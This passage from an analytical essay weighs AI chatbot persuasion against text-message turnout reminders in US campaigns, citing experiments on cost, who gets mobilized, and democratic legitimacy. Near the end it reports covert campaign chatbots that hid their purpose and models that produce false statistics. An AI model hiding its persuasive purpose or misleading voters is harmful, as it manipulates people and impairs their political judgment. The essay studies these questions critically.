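The chatbot and the video moved opinion by about the same amount, 0.36 and 0.35 points on a three-question index scored from 1 to 5. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Having the chatbot pose as a human made no measurable difference, which suggests that a campaign loses little persuasive power by disclosing the AI to people who are already talking to it.

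The second experiment, in March 2025, had 5,267 participants and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This time the videos were campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

| Position argued | Chatbot's effect on support (points) | Ad's effect on support (points) |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for illegal immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| No increase in the minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Restroom access for transgender people | 6.0 | 9.8 |

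Averaged over the three issues, the ads did 0.1 points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the full five-point scale, the ads had a small but statistically significant lead.

Newer models have since outperformed ads, by about half on the tuition question in Chen and colleagues' August 2025 experiment. But those chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier experiments, so some of the improvement may come from length. Campaign texts have to be short, so the earlier result could be the better guide for them.

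### The cost of a persuaded voter

To find out what a conversation costs, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. The ads drew 650 clicks but only 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. The ads cost $3.63 per conversation, and running the model added about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68.

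They then assumed that each conversation would have an effect of 5 percentage points, their estimate of the effect after five weeks in the first survey experiment. At that rate, persuading one person takes 20 conversations and costs about $74.

Two other ways of finding people were cheaper. Offering $1 for a conversation lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per persuaded person, although 59 percent of the people who opened the paid chat said nothing. Recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded person. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives almost the same range for the journal version, $48 to $75.

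For the video, the researchers used YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals told them that such ads cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. The researchers assumed that one view would persuade 0.05 percent of viewers, so it takes 2,000 views, or $100, to persuade one person.

The 5-point effect is uncertain. The paper describes it as the effect on the tuition question, but its appendix gives 7 points for that question after five weeks, and 5 is closer to the average of the three questions in the index. Using 7 would lower all of these costs by a little under a third but would not change the comparison between chatbot and video.

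### Discounting both effects

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because the researchers discounted the video's survey effect by 99 percent but did not discount the chatbot's.

The researchers discounted the video's effect because people in a survey have to watch it, while YouTube viewers can look away. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain one day after someone saw the video as a real YouTube ad. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. The researchers used the lowest answer, a 99 percent discount, because real campaign effects are often minimal and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They also used the highest price for the ads. Google's figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views would put the cost at $5 to $16 per persuaded person, even with the same discount.

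Nobody asked the experts about chatbots. The table shows what happens if the same share of the survey effect survives for both.

| Share of survey effect that survives | Video, cost per persuaded person | Chatbot, cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $74 |

The published comparison is between the video's cost in the first row and the chatbot's in the last. Within any row, the chatbot costs about 74 times as much as the video, because the two have the same effect but a conversation costs $3.68 and a view costs 5 cents. If the chatbot were one and a half times as persuasive as the ad, as in the newer experiment, the ratio would fall to about 49.

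Applying the same discount to both is probably too harsh on the chatbot. Someone who answers a chatbot is paying at least some attention, and the $3.68 already includes the cost of everyone who ignored the ad, whereas the 5 cents pays for a view by someone who may not be watching. But the chatbot clearly needs some discount, because the survey effect comes from conversations in which people typically wrote four or five messages, while the $3.68 pays for one in which they may have written only one message. The people recruited through Meta also seemed harder to persuade or engage, as noted earlier.

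If the video keeps 1 percent of its survey effect, the chatbot has to keep at least 74 percent to be cheaper. The chatbot costs more even with its full survey effect if the video keeps 14 percent. The study therefore doesn't establish that AI persuasion is cheaper than advertising. The $7 price for a vote is also unrealistic, because it is based on a single ad view moving opinion by 0.7 points. In real general elections, the average effect of persuasive mail and advertising is too small to distinguish from zero.

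### Limits on scale

A campaign that wants more video views can usually buy them. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people. Under the researchers' assumptions, the ads would persuade 21,000 of them.

Conversations are harder to buy in large numbers. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade only 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad that offered $1, and 73 wrote at least two messages. If half of American adults saw such an ad and responded at that rate, there would be 1.1 million conversations, which would persuade about 57,000 people. Showing it to every voter in a House district of 300,000 voters would produce about 2,650 conversations and persuade about 130 people.

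Even this may be optimistic, because the ads came from a university, and people tend to respond more to universities than to other survey sponsors. The price would probably rise too, since a larger campaign would have to reach beyond the people most willing to chat, and political ads get more expensive as an election approaches.

Campaigns would save the cost of finding voters if voters started conversations themselves, but people rarely use chatbots to discuss elections. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 percent, and even those went to Claude rather than to a candidate's assistant.

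### A reminder text against a conversation

The cost study compares two kinds of persuasion. Comparing persuasion with mobilization requires the cost per net vote of each, calculated with the formulas from the first section.

Suppose a reminder text costs 7 cents, raises turnout by 0.25 points, as in the Vote.org trial, and goes to a list on which 80 percent are supporters. Each text then yields

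0.0025 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.0015 net votes,

and the cost is $0.07 / 0.0015, or about $47 per net vote.

Now suppose a campaign pays $3.68 for a conversation with someone who has a 70 percent chance of voting. If the conversation raises the chance of choosing the candidate by *d*, it yields 2 × 0.7 × *d* net votes. To match the reminder, *d* has to satisfy

$3.68 / (1.4 × *d*) = $47,

which gives 0.056. The conversation must therefore move vote choice by about 5.6 points, and the effect has to last until election day. If only a third of it survives, as with the American presidential chatbots after a month, the immediate effect would have to be about 17 points.

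The next table shows what each net vote would cost at $3.68 per conversation, using effects from earlier sections. The first and third effects come from field experiments with human contact, and the others come from surveys. The survey effects on support for candidates were measured right after the conversation, so they don't account for later fading.

| Effect assumed for the conversation | Change in vote choice (points) | Cost per net vote |
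|---|---|---|
| Late personal contact in general elections | 0.6 | $453 |
| Harris and Trump chatbots | 1.3 | $200 |
| Contact in ballot measure elections | 3.2 | $81 |
| Canadian candidate chatbots | 4.6 | $58 |
| Tuition chatbot after five weeks | 5.0 | $53 |

None of them beats $47, although the last two come close. The last one is an effect on a policy opinion, which is usually easier to change than a preference between candidates.

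The $47 is uncertain too. Each row below changes one assumption about the reminder.

| Assumption about the reminder | Cost per net vote | Effect a $3.68 conversation needs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $47 | 5.6 |
| 90% supporters | $35 | 7.5 |
| 60% supporters | $140 | 1.9 |
| Three texts per person for the same effect | $140 | 1.9 |
| Turnout effect of 0.22 points | $53 | 5.0 |
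| Turnout effect of 0.05 points | $233 | 1.1 |
| Turnout effect of 0.58 points | $20 | 13.1 |

The last three rows use Mann and Haenschen's estimates for cold texts. They are the average for major elections, the bottom of its 95 percent interval, and the average for low-profile elections.

The two $140 rows matter most in practice. A campaign that can't identify its supporters well loses most of the value of a reminder. The turnout trials also often tested a series of texts rather than one. If it takes three texts to raise turnout by 0.25 points, a conversation that moved vote choice by 2 points would cost less per vote.

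The target's chance of voting also matters, but less. If that chance is 90 percent rather than 70, the conversation needs an effect of 4.4 points instead of 5.6. At 50 percent, the effect must be 7.9 points.

### Costs that AI removes and costs that it leaves

AI removes most of the labor cost. As Carroll points out, campaigns need to attend to each reply to their texts, including questions about polling places, opinions on the candidates, and requests to stop that don't use the word "stop." A language model can handle nearly all of this, and it can also draft and translate the texts. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* quotes the head of Convos, who says its assistant answers within 30 seconds "in any language," which few volunteer teams can do.

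A campaign that uses AI still has to pay for phone numbers and for each text it sends, and it still needs voters to read the texts. In the Meta test, finding a person willing to talk accounted for $3.63 of the $3.68 cost of a conversation. A free model would therefore have cut that cost by just over 1 percent.

AI saves little on reminders, because they never took much labor. If a staff member spends $500 worth of time writing a text that goes to 100,000 people, the writing costs half a cent per recipient. Even if AI wrote it for free, the total cost per recipient would fall only from 7.5 cents to 7. Better phone data may help more. The estimated effect of Vote.org's texts rose to 0.42 points when its evaluators excluded doubtful numbers and people who had received only early-voting texts. At that rate, each net vote would cost about $28.

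AI saves much more on conversations. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that conversations with the Harris and Trump chatbots lasted roughly six minutes. A human paid a hypothetical $20 an hour would cost $2 for that time, so a conversation with someone found through Meta would cost $5.63 with a human and $3.68 with AI. To be as cost-effective as the reminder text, the human would have to move vote choice by 8.6 points and the AI by 5.6. The saving would be smaller if the worker handled several text conversations at once, as many can.

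AI makes the largest difference once a voter has replied to a text. The campaign has already paid for the text, so the only remaining cost is answering the reply. Suppose the conversation that follows moves vote choice by 1.3 points, as conversations with the Harris and Trump chatbots did. With a paid worker, each conversation costs $2, or about $110 per net vote, so the campaign would do better to spend the money on more reminders. With AI, each conversation costs 5 cents, or less than $3 per net vote, so the campaign should answer everyone who replies.

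The same is true of mobilization. If a conversation about when and how to vote raises turnout by 4.1 points, as Nickerson and Rogers's planning calls did, and 80 percent of the people who reply are supporters, each net vote costs about $81 with a paid worker and $2 with AI. So cheap labor favors conversations over one-way messages, but it does not clearly favor persuasion over mobilization. At these effect sizes, planning conversations yield about 2.5 net votes per 100 people and persuasive ones about 1.8. With effects as large as those in Canada, persuasive conversations would yield 6.4.

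These low costs apply only to the few people who reply. A reminder campaign that texts 1,000 people for a total of $70 gains 1.5 net votes from the texts alone, at $47 per net vote. If 9 people reply, about the rate in Wisconsin, planning conversations add 0.2 net votes for 45 cents, and the campaign's average cost per net vote falls to about $41. If 50 people reply, it falls to about $27.

Texting can also be an expensive way to find people to persuade. Wisconsin Public Radio reported 1.1 million recipients and 10,000 replies, which at 7 cents a text works out to almost $8 per conversation. To be as cost-effective as the reminder, each conversation would have to move vote choice by 12 percentage points. At a 5 percent reply rate, the lower end of the range that the texting firm Vector Political gave NPR, a conversation would cost $1.45 and would have to move vote choice by 2.2 points. These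 figures assume that every reply leads to a conversation, but many people reply only to opt out. Doubling the reply rate would roughly halve the cost per conversation, a larger saving than any cut in the price of the AI model could produce.

### Saturation and rivalry

These calculations price the next text or conversation at today's conditions. If AI outreach becomes common, the conditions will change.

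Each additional contact adds less turnout than the one before. Mann and Haenschen cite experiments in which additional mobilization contacts had diminishing returns, and the automated calls described earlier worked better when made three times than six. If each reminder added half as much turnout as the previous one, and the first cost $47 per net vote, the second would cost $93 and the third $187. A campaign that had sent two reminders could then gain more votes per dollar from the Canadian type of conversation, at $58, than from a third reminder. Cheap texting can therefore shift a campaign toward persuasion, because the campaign runs out of useful reminders to send.

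When both campaigns remind their own supporters to vote, more people vote but the margin may hardly move. If each spends $100,000 at $47 per net vote, each gains about 2,100 votes and the margin stays the same. A campaign that stopped would fall about 2,100 votes behind, so both have a reason to keep paying. Persuasion can cancel out in the same way when both sides talk to the same undecided voters.

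Saturation may hurt persuasion sooner than mobilization. The two campaigns send reminders mostly to different people but try to persuade many of the same ones, so undecided voters could hear from both sides' assistants. However, supporters also get texts from candidates for other offices, party committees and civic groups.

If both sides have equally good AI, the advantage may go to whoever reaches more people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more across digital content than persuasiveness does, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. They also suggest that equal access would give leverage to the companies that supply the models, because those companies could decide what positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could help small groups compete with richer ones. A small campaign that could never afford staff to answer voters gains more from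 a 5-cent reply than a large one with hundreds of volunteers, though the large campaign can still buy more texts.

Reply rates could fall as voters receive more of these texts. At 7 cents a text, a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises the cost of each reply from $7 to $14. Something similar happened to phone calls, where contact rates at professional call centers fell by five-sixths in about two decades. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told NPR that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate."

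An extra text may annoy a voter into ignoring or blocking later ones, including those from the sender's allies, so no single campaign bears all the harm. The sender can also lose out, because a supporter who opts out after a persuasive text in September can't receive a reminder from the same campaign in November. Campaigns should therefore weigh these lost reminders when deciding whether to send early persuasive texts, though nobody appears to have measured them.

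### Conditions for a shift

A campaign gains more from spending its next dollar on mobilization when

price of a reminder / (rise in turnout × (2*s* − 1)) < price of a conversation / (2 × turnout chance × change in vote choice),

where *s* is the share of supporters among the people it contacts.

AI would push campaigns toward mobilization if conversations remained scarce and reminders became more effective. Better information about who is a supporter would help most. Raising the share of supporters among the people contacted from 60 to 80 percent cuts the cost of a net vote by two-thirds, from $140 to $47. Replies to texts could provide some of that information. The case for mobilization is strongest in a general election with well-known candidates, where late persuasion has little effect and the campaign has many supporters who often stay home.

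Persuasion would compare better with mobilization in primaries, ballot measures and nonpartisan races, where voters know less and have no party label to guide them. It would also need reply rates well above Wisconsin's. To match a turnout reminder at a 5 percent reply rate, a conversation would only have to move vote choice by 2.2 points, less than the average effect of human contact in ballot measure elections. But turnout effects are also larger in low-profile races. If the reminder raised turnout by 0.58 points, it would cost only $20 per net vote, and the same conversation would have to move vote choice by 5.2 points to match it.

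Campaigns would do more persuasion and more mobilization if AI mainly removed the cost of answering people. They could text both supporters and undecided voters, then have an AI assistant help the supporters plan to vote and give the undecided voters reasons to choose the candidate. Persuasion seems to work better early, even though its effects fade, while reminders are most useful close to the election. A campaign that spreads its texts over several months may therefore not have to choose between the two until voters tire of the texts.

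AI could also increase mobilization by freeing volunteers to canvass, even if it contacts no one about turnout itself. An AI assistant that handles 10,000 six-minute conversations in place of volunteers frees 1,000 hours of their time. Suppose they spend those hours canvassing supporters at 15 doors an hour. Assuming one targeted voter per door and Mann and Haenschen's estimate of 0.61 points per person targeted in a major election, the 15,000 visits would add about 90 voters, or 55 net votes on a list with 80 percent supporters.

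## Whose turnout rises

In the United States, voter contact tends to raise turnout most among people who vote some of the time. This can make the electorate either more equal or less equal, depending on the kind of contact and how one measures equality. With AI outreach, the effect may depend more on whom campaigns choose to contact, and cheaper conversations do little to change that choice.

### How the same average can hide different outcomes

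A hypothetical campaign contacts 1,000 frequent voters, 80 percent of whom would vote without contact, and 1,000 infrequent voters, 20 percent of whom would. The contact produces 80 extra voters, raising overall turnout by 4 percentage points. The table shows four ways those 80 could be divided between the groups.

| Extra voters (frequent + infrequent) | Turnout, frequent | Turnout, infrequent | Gap (points) | Infrequent voters' share of the electorate |
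|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 80% | 20% | 60 | 20.0% |
| 20 + 60 | 82% | 26% | 56 | 24.1% |
| 40 + 40 | 84% | 24% | 60 | 22.2% |
| 60 + 20 | 86% | 22% | 64 | 20.4% |
| 70 + 10 | 87% | 21% | 66 | 19.4% |

In the 60 + 20 row, the turnout gap widens, but infrequent voters become a slightly larger share of the electorate. So few of them voted before that 20 more is a 10 percent increase, while 60 more frequent voters is only a 7.5 percent increase. Much of the disagreement about mobilization and inequality comes from treating the turnout gap and the share of the electorate as the same measure.

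### Three re-analyses of turnout experiments

Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009), in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote*, re-analyzed 11 canvassing experiments to find out which voters respond. In their model, contact affects only people who are close to indifferent about voting, and who they are depends on how much interest the election attracts. Regular voters turn out for a presidential election anyway, so contact affects people who seldom vote. In an obscure primary, people who seldom vote will stay home even if canvassed, so contact affects regular voters instead. Arceneaux and Nickerson measured interest in each election by turnout in the control group, according to graduate students' notes on Wikisum, and the experiments fitted their model.

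A later canvassing trial partly supports this. *Effective Campaign Strategies*, a brief from the research network EGAP, reports that canvassing in a high-profile election could raise turnout among people unlikely to vote. But among mail voters, it barely changed turnout for likely voters and lowered it for those moderately likely to vote.

Ryan Enos, Anthony Fowler and Lynn Vavreck studied 24 experiments with 1.2 million voters and were more pessimistic. *Get out the vote interventions increase inequality in voter turnout* (Enos and Fowler 2014) summarizes their study. For each experiment, they used the control group to estimate everyone's propensity to vote (the chance of voting without contact) from voting history and facts such as age. They then tested whether the effect of contact rose or fell with propensity. On average it rose, so contact widened the turnout gap.

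An earlier version of the study, in Fowler's doctoral dissertation, covers 26 interventions. Contact raised turnout more among high-propensity voters in 18 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Only two interventions had a significantly larger effect among low-propensity voters. Across all 26, contact raised turnout by about 4.1 points among people two standard deviations above the average propensity and 2.5 points among people two standard deviations below it. In survey data, high-propensity voters also had higher family incomes, by about $6,000 per standard deviation of propensity, and were less supportive of raising the minimum wage.

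The 2006 Michigan letter that listed neighbors' voting records affected high-propensity voters more in percentage points but low-propensity voters more in relative terms. In Fowler's model, the letter raised turnout by 11.2 points among high-propensity voters, about 56 percent of whom would have voted without it, and by 4.8 points among low-propensity voters, about 4 percent of whom would have. The gap between the groups therefore widened by about 6 points, while turnout rose by a fifth in the high group and more than doubled in the low group. A more flexible estimate puts the effect on the least likely voters at only about 2 points, which would still raise their turnout by half.

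Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues (2025), in *Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality*, focus on this distinction in a much larger re-analysis of 256 treatments from 122 experiments. They sorted people into five groups by propensity to vote and found the largest effects in the middle. They measured inequality by comparing the propensities of people who voted with those of everyone eligible. On this measure, contact reduced inequality on average, and more effective contact reduced it more.

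This study is probably the best guide to the average result, because it draws on far more experiments and doesn't assume that effects rise or fall steadily with propensity to vote. It also found no sign that the pattern depends on how prominent the election is, which counts against Arceneaux and Nickerson's model. But the effects peaked among people with middling propensity only in American experiments, so the results may not carry over between countries.

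### Text messages to young Finns

*Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages* (Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues, 2024) studied 51,101 people aged 18 to 29 before Finland's first county elections in January 2022. The Ministry of Justice texted a random 60 percent of them twice, the day before early voting began and the day before election day. The texts raised turnout by 0.9 percentage points, from about 31 percent. The plainest reminder had the largest effect, 1.6 points, while a version about influencing public services added only 0.2.

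The researchers predicted how likely each person was to vote from background facts such as age, education and family income, without using past votes. Turnout rose by 2.0 points in the quarter least likely to vote and by 1.2 points in the middle half. In the quarter most likely to vote, it fell by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. A second prediction method put the largest effect in the middle half instead, at 1.5 points, so it isn't certain that turnout rose most among the least likely voters. Neither method showed an increase among the most likely voters.

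Grouping people by past voting seems to give the opposite result. The texts raised turnout by 2.8 points among people who had voted in the 2021 municipal elections, but by only 0.6 points among those who hadn't. The two results are consistent because the largest effect, 6.2 points, was among people whose backgrounds suggested they would stay home but who had voted in 2021. They probably meant to vote again and needed only a reminder.

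The texts also seemed to raise turnout among other members of recipients' households. The increase was 1.4 points, larger than among recipients, and was again concentrated among people with a low or middling propensity to vote. But that estimate has a standard error of about half a point, and the much larger Swedish trial found a far smaller spillover and a drop in turnout among household members who seldom vote. The Finnish result is therefore weak evidence that texts reduce turnout inequality through their effect on other household members.

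### How these results can all hold

An "infrequent voter" can be a person who seldom votes or a member of a group that seldom votes. The Finnish texts mostly raised turnout among people who belonged to such a group but had voted recently. This narrowed the gap between social groups but left out most people who had skipped the previous election. The pattern fits Arceneaux and Nickerson's idea that people with a habit of voting are the easiest to mobilize in a low-profile election. Enos, Fowler and Vavreck's propensity scores combine past voting with demographics, so they can't separate the two.

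The kind of contact also affects whose turnout rises, because frequent voters are easier to reach at the door and by phone. Fowler calculates that in the 1998 New Haven experiment, each standard deviation increase in a person's propensity to vote raised the chance of reaching them by 5 percentage points at the door and 12 by phone. The effect per person targeted can therefore be larger for frequent voters even if everyone who has the conversation responds equally. A text arrives whether or not anyone is home, although people can ignore it.

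Two of Fowler's 26 interventions resemble what an AI texting program does, and neither clearly raised turnout more among frequent voters than among infrequent ones. In the 2006 text trial, the estimated effect was larger for infrequent voters, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Nickerson and Rogers's planning calls had almost exactly the same effect per person targeted at every level of propensity to vote.

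### Who never gets the message

These experiments show how people respond once they are on a list. A partisan campaign leaves many people off its list, such as those who have no matching phone number, have no voting record or are predicted to support another party. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warns of a "large and growing" gap between rich and poor in campaign activity, and links it to campaigns' use of voting histories and microtargeting.

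Even the Finnish government's nonpartisan program missed most of its intended audience, because the company it hired found phone numbers for only 18.2 percent of the young people on the electronic voting register. Those it found had average incomes 17 percent higher than others their age in the same municipalities, and 4 percent of them were immigrants, compared with 7 percent of the others.

Several such filters in a row can matter more than any difference in how richer and poorer citizens respond to a text. In a hypothetical example, 90 percent of richer citizens are registered, the campaign finds phone numbers for 80 percent of those, and it is confident enough about the politics of 70 percent of the people with numbers to text them. For poorer citizens the figures are 70, 60 and 50 percent. The campaign then texts 50 percent of the richer group and 21 percent of the poorer one. If each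 text raises the recipient's chance of voting by 0.25 percentage points, turnout rises by about 0.13 points in the richer group and 0.05 in the poorer one, so the gap widens even though both groups respond equally to the texts.

### Longer lists or more messages

Cheaper contact could reduce this inequality if campaigns used the savings to reach people they now leave out, but they could instead send more messages to people already on their lists. The cost estimates in the previous section suggest which they would choose.

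If each reminder adds half as much turnout as the last, the first three reminders to a list with 80 percent supporters cost $47, $93 and $187 per net vote. A first reminder to new people, only 60 percent of whom are supporters, costs $140. The campaign should therefore text its existing list twice before it texts anyone new, and if it won't pay more than $100 per net vote, it shouldn't text the new people at all.

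The price of a text would have to fall from 7 cents to below 5 to change that decision. AI saves little on the text itself, and it makes follow-up conversations cheaper only with people who received a text. Because of the consent rule for AI voice calls, savings on calling would also come mainly from calls to people already close to the campaign.

Campaigns may have even less reason to add people to their lists if repeated contact keeps working. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the most heavily targeted states, mainly through traditional ground campaigning, and found no evidence of diminishing returns. Each side made roughly 200 million contacts that year. Texts may lose their effect sooner than visits do, but if they didn't, a second reminder would raise turnout as much as the first, and campaigns would keep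 texting the same supporters.

Better information could lengthen campaigns' contact lists more than lower prices could. If a campaign learned which of the people added were its supporters, it could remind them to vote for less than $47 per net vote. But it can't learn this from replies unless it first texts people whose politics it doesn't know. A nonpartisan group doesn't need to predict anyone's party, so it could use cheap outreach to contact many of the people that campaigns skip.

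AI could also help people who don't speak the language a campaign normally uses. The Finnish reminders were only in Finnish and Swedish, although non-citizen permanent residents could vote in the county elections. The estimated effect on immigrants was −0.9 points. The analysis included fewer than 2,000 immigrants, so this isn't evidence that the texts discouraged them, but Hirvonen and colleagues suggest that messages in people's own languages might work better. A language model can write such messages and answer the replies, but whether this raises turnout is untested. The campaign would still need to know which language to start in and have someone who can check what the model wrote.

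### Who talks to a political chatbot

All the turnout effects in this section come from outreach that didn't use a language model, so applying them to AI outreach is an inference. Researchers have measured who uses chatbots for political information and how different users judge them, which helps a little in guessing who might reply to AI outreach.

Interest in getting political information from AI chatbots seems highest among some of the groups that campaigns find hardest to mobilize. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 percent planned to use chatbots this way, and young voters and voters of color were the most likely to say so (caucusai, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election*, 2026). Stanford Impact Labs notes that people with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use ordinary voter guides, and some of them may find a chatbot easier. *Learn, Explore and Reflect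 by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that explains party positions, describes one participant who found it hard to phrase a good Google search and preferred asking the chatbot.

The same study found that users further to the right were more likely to think the chatbot was biased, with each step to the right on the political scale raising the odds by about a third. If this distrust extends to campaign assistants, AI outreach could work less well for Republicans. But a conservative voter might well trust a conservative candidate's assistant more than a neutral one.

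But choosing to ask a chatbot about an election is different from answering a text from a stranger. The poll covered only registered voters and measured their plans, not their behavior. The Wisconsin program published no breakdown of its 10,000 replies by age, race or voting history, so it is unclear whether they came from people who seldom vote or people who already follow politics closely.

At present reply rates, the difference would be small either way. If 1.5 percent of frequent voters and 0.5 percent of infrequent voters replied, and a planning conversation raised turnout among those who replied by 4.1 points in both groups, the conversations would add 0.06 points to turnout among the frequent voters texted and 0.02 points among the infrequent ones. The gap would widen by 0.04 points. People left off the list would lose more from missing the opening text, which might have added 0.25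 points, than from missing the conversation.

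## What a shift would mean for democratic legitimacy

A shift toward mobilization would not clearly make elections more or less legitimate. Reminding supporters to vote doesn't change their opinions, but it lets campaigns influence who votes without giving their opponents' supporters a reason to change their minds. AI persuasion offers reasons, although some may be false and voters may not know who is behind them.

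Roughly, an election is legitimate if even the losers have good reason to accept the result. Legitimacy plausibly requires citizens to have about equal influence and to be able to judge for themselves. It also requires candidates to answer to people beyond their own base.

### Equal influence

In *Unequal Participation*, Lijphart (1997) called low turnout a serious democratic problem, largely because turnout is unequal. Poorer citizens vote less and so have less influence. Turnout is especially low in midterm and local elections. On this view, campaigns make an election more legitimate by bringing more poor citizens to the polls, not by persuading people who already vote.

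Campaigns mobilize their own supporters, and their contact lists tend to leave out poorer people. Lijphart's remedies, by contrast, apply to everyone. They include easier registration, weekend voting and compulsory voting, which he thought could maximize turnout by itself. If everyone had to vote, campaigns would gain little from mobilization and would have to compete by persuading people.

Selective mobilization can raise turnout and still make the result less representative. Suppose 48,000 eligible voters in a district prefer candidate A and 52,000 prefer candidate B. If 55 percent of each group votes, B wins by 2,200 votes. If A's campaign raises turnout among its supporters to 60 percent, A wins by 200. More people have voted and nobody has changed their mind, but the candidate most eligible voters preferred has lost. B's campaign could have done the same for its own supporters. Texts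 also raise turnout by far less than 5 points, so they could reverse a result this way only in a very close race.

Mobilizing people for other kinds of political action raises a similar problem. Dalton (2020) argues in *Political Inequality and the Democratic Process* that turnout has fallen mostly among less-educated citizens, while direct political action has grown mostly among people of higher social status. Chatbots that collect petition signatures could widen that gap if the people who talk to them are already politically active.

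With persuasion, the inequality is between campaigns. Bailey and Torres argue that cheap chatbots help poorly funded campaigns compete, while critics worry that the advantage will go to whoever can pay for the best model. Chen and colleagues found that models differ in persuasiveness, but the model is a small part of the cost. At 7 cents a text, contacting 1.1 million people in Wisconsin would cost $77,000, while answering 10,000 replies at 5 cents each would cost $500. Giving every campaign the same model would therefore leave most of the inequality in place.

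### Candidates and their base

If elections depend on turnout, candidates may have more reason to excite their base than to win over anyone else. Hall and Thompson (2018), in *Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?*, seemed to show that this strategy backfires. They studied US House elections from 2006 to 2014, measuring how extreme candidates were by the mix of donations they received. They then compared districts where the more extreme candidate had barely won a party's primary with those where that candidate had barely lost. Parties with extreme nominees did worse in the general election, apparently because those nominees brought out the opposing base more than their own.

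They attributed this to people's dislike of a candidate growing faster the further the candidate's views are from their own. Suppose political positions run from 0 to 10, with a party's base at 2 and the opposing base at 8, and dislike equals the square of the distance. Replacing a moderate nominee at 4 with an extreme one at 2 lowers the base's dislike from 4 to 0, but raises the opposing base's dislike from 16 to 36. The opposing base therefore has more reason to react.

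The evidence for this is much weaker than it first looked. *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'* (Hall and Thompson, 2025) reports that questions from the political scientist Adam Bonica led Hall and Thompson to a flaw. In districts that had narrowly nominated the more extreme candidate, the party's share of the previous presidential vote was already about 6 to 12 points lower. When they adjusted for this, the estimated effects shrank and most were no longer statistically significant. They now say that the 2006–2014 evidence "should not be relied on." In a larger sample from 1980 to 2012, extreme nominees still lowered their party's vote share by 4 to 5 points, but that result doesn't show whether turnout was the reason or whether the penalty persists.

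Bonica, Rhee and Studen (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion*, compared different contests on the same ballot in the same precinct, so the electorate was the same. A one-standard-deviation shift in the midpoint between the two candidates' positions reduced a candidate's vote share by 0.6 percentage points on average. They conclude that moderate candidates gain only modestly from how voters choose between candidates, and that turnout effects probably matter more. The risk of losing swing voters therefore seems to restrain candidates only weakly, and it is unclear whether extreme candidates gain or lose through turnout.

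If extreme candidates lose because the other side hears about them and turns out to vote, AI outreach could weaken that restraint. A candidate could try making extreme appeals only in private texts to supporters, which might excite the base without alarming anyone else, unless a recipient made the texts public.

Persuasion gives a campaign a reason to talk to people outside its base, but candidates may not stand behind what an AI assistant tells those people. When an outside group ran an assistant in Wisconsin, Chris Taylor's campaign said it did not control it and that voters should "independently examine" the candidates, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. If the assistant had made a promise on Taylor's behalf, voters could hardly have held her to it.

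### Persuasion, pressure and manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. In their account, persuasion openly appeals to a person's ability to decide, by offering arguments or incentives. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, but the person knows it. Manipulation steers people's decisions through influence that is hidden from them.

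In this account, whether influence is manipulative depends on whether people are aware of it, not on whether it leads them to a good decision. In one example, friends openly parade drinks in front of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. This isn't manipulation, because the person knows what is happening. In another, friends secretly plan to discourage someone from drinking by posting articles about alcohol and weight gain where that person will see them. This is manipulation, even though the person agrees that not drinking is the better choice.

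By this test, a campaign assistant that openly argues for its candidate is not manipulative, even if it is very persistent. The chatbots in the petition experiments and the covert assistant in the eight-week trial were manipulative because they hid their purpose, and would have been even if everything they said was true. Because the covert assistant had so little effect, Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company could change many minds only by persuading people openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

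Inaccurate claims are a separate problem. If a model produces a false statistic by mistake, nobody has manipulated the voter, but the error still impairs the voter's judgment. A persuasive assistant can therefore leave people less able to judge for themselves even when its purpose is disclosed.

Social pressure to vote can also pass the hidden-influence test. Recipients of the Michigan letter about neighbors' voting records could see how the sender was trying to influence them. The letter wasn't coercive either, because most people who would have stayed home without it still did.

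Milder messages are harder to classify. Some people who got Vote.org's social pressure text may have taken its thanks for being registered as politeness and missed the pressure. A gentle message could therefore be more manipulative than a harsh one. A campaign could also use a model to find people who are sensitive to shame, and they would not know why they got the message. Susser and colleagues warn that digital surveillance makes it easy to find such weaknesses.

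Social pressure isn't acceptable just because it passes the test. The Michigan letter still exposed neighbors' voting records and relied on embarrassment. Susser and colleagues note that the philosopher Marcia Baron counts applying pressure as a form of manipulation. By her standard, some mobilization is less respectful than an honest argument about a candidate.

### Whether disclosure is enough

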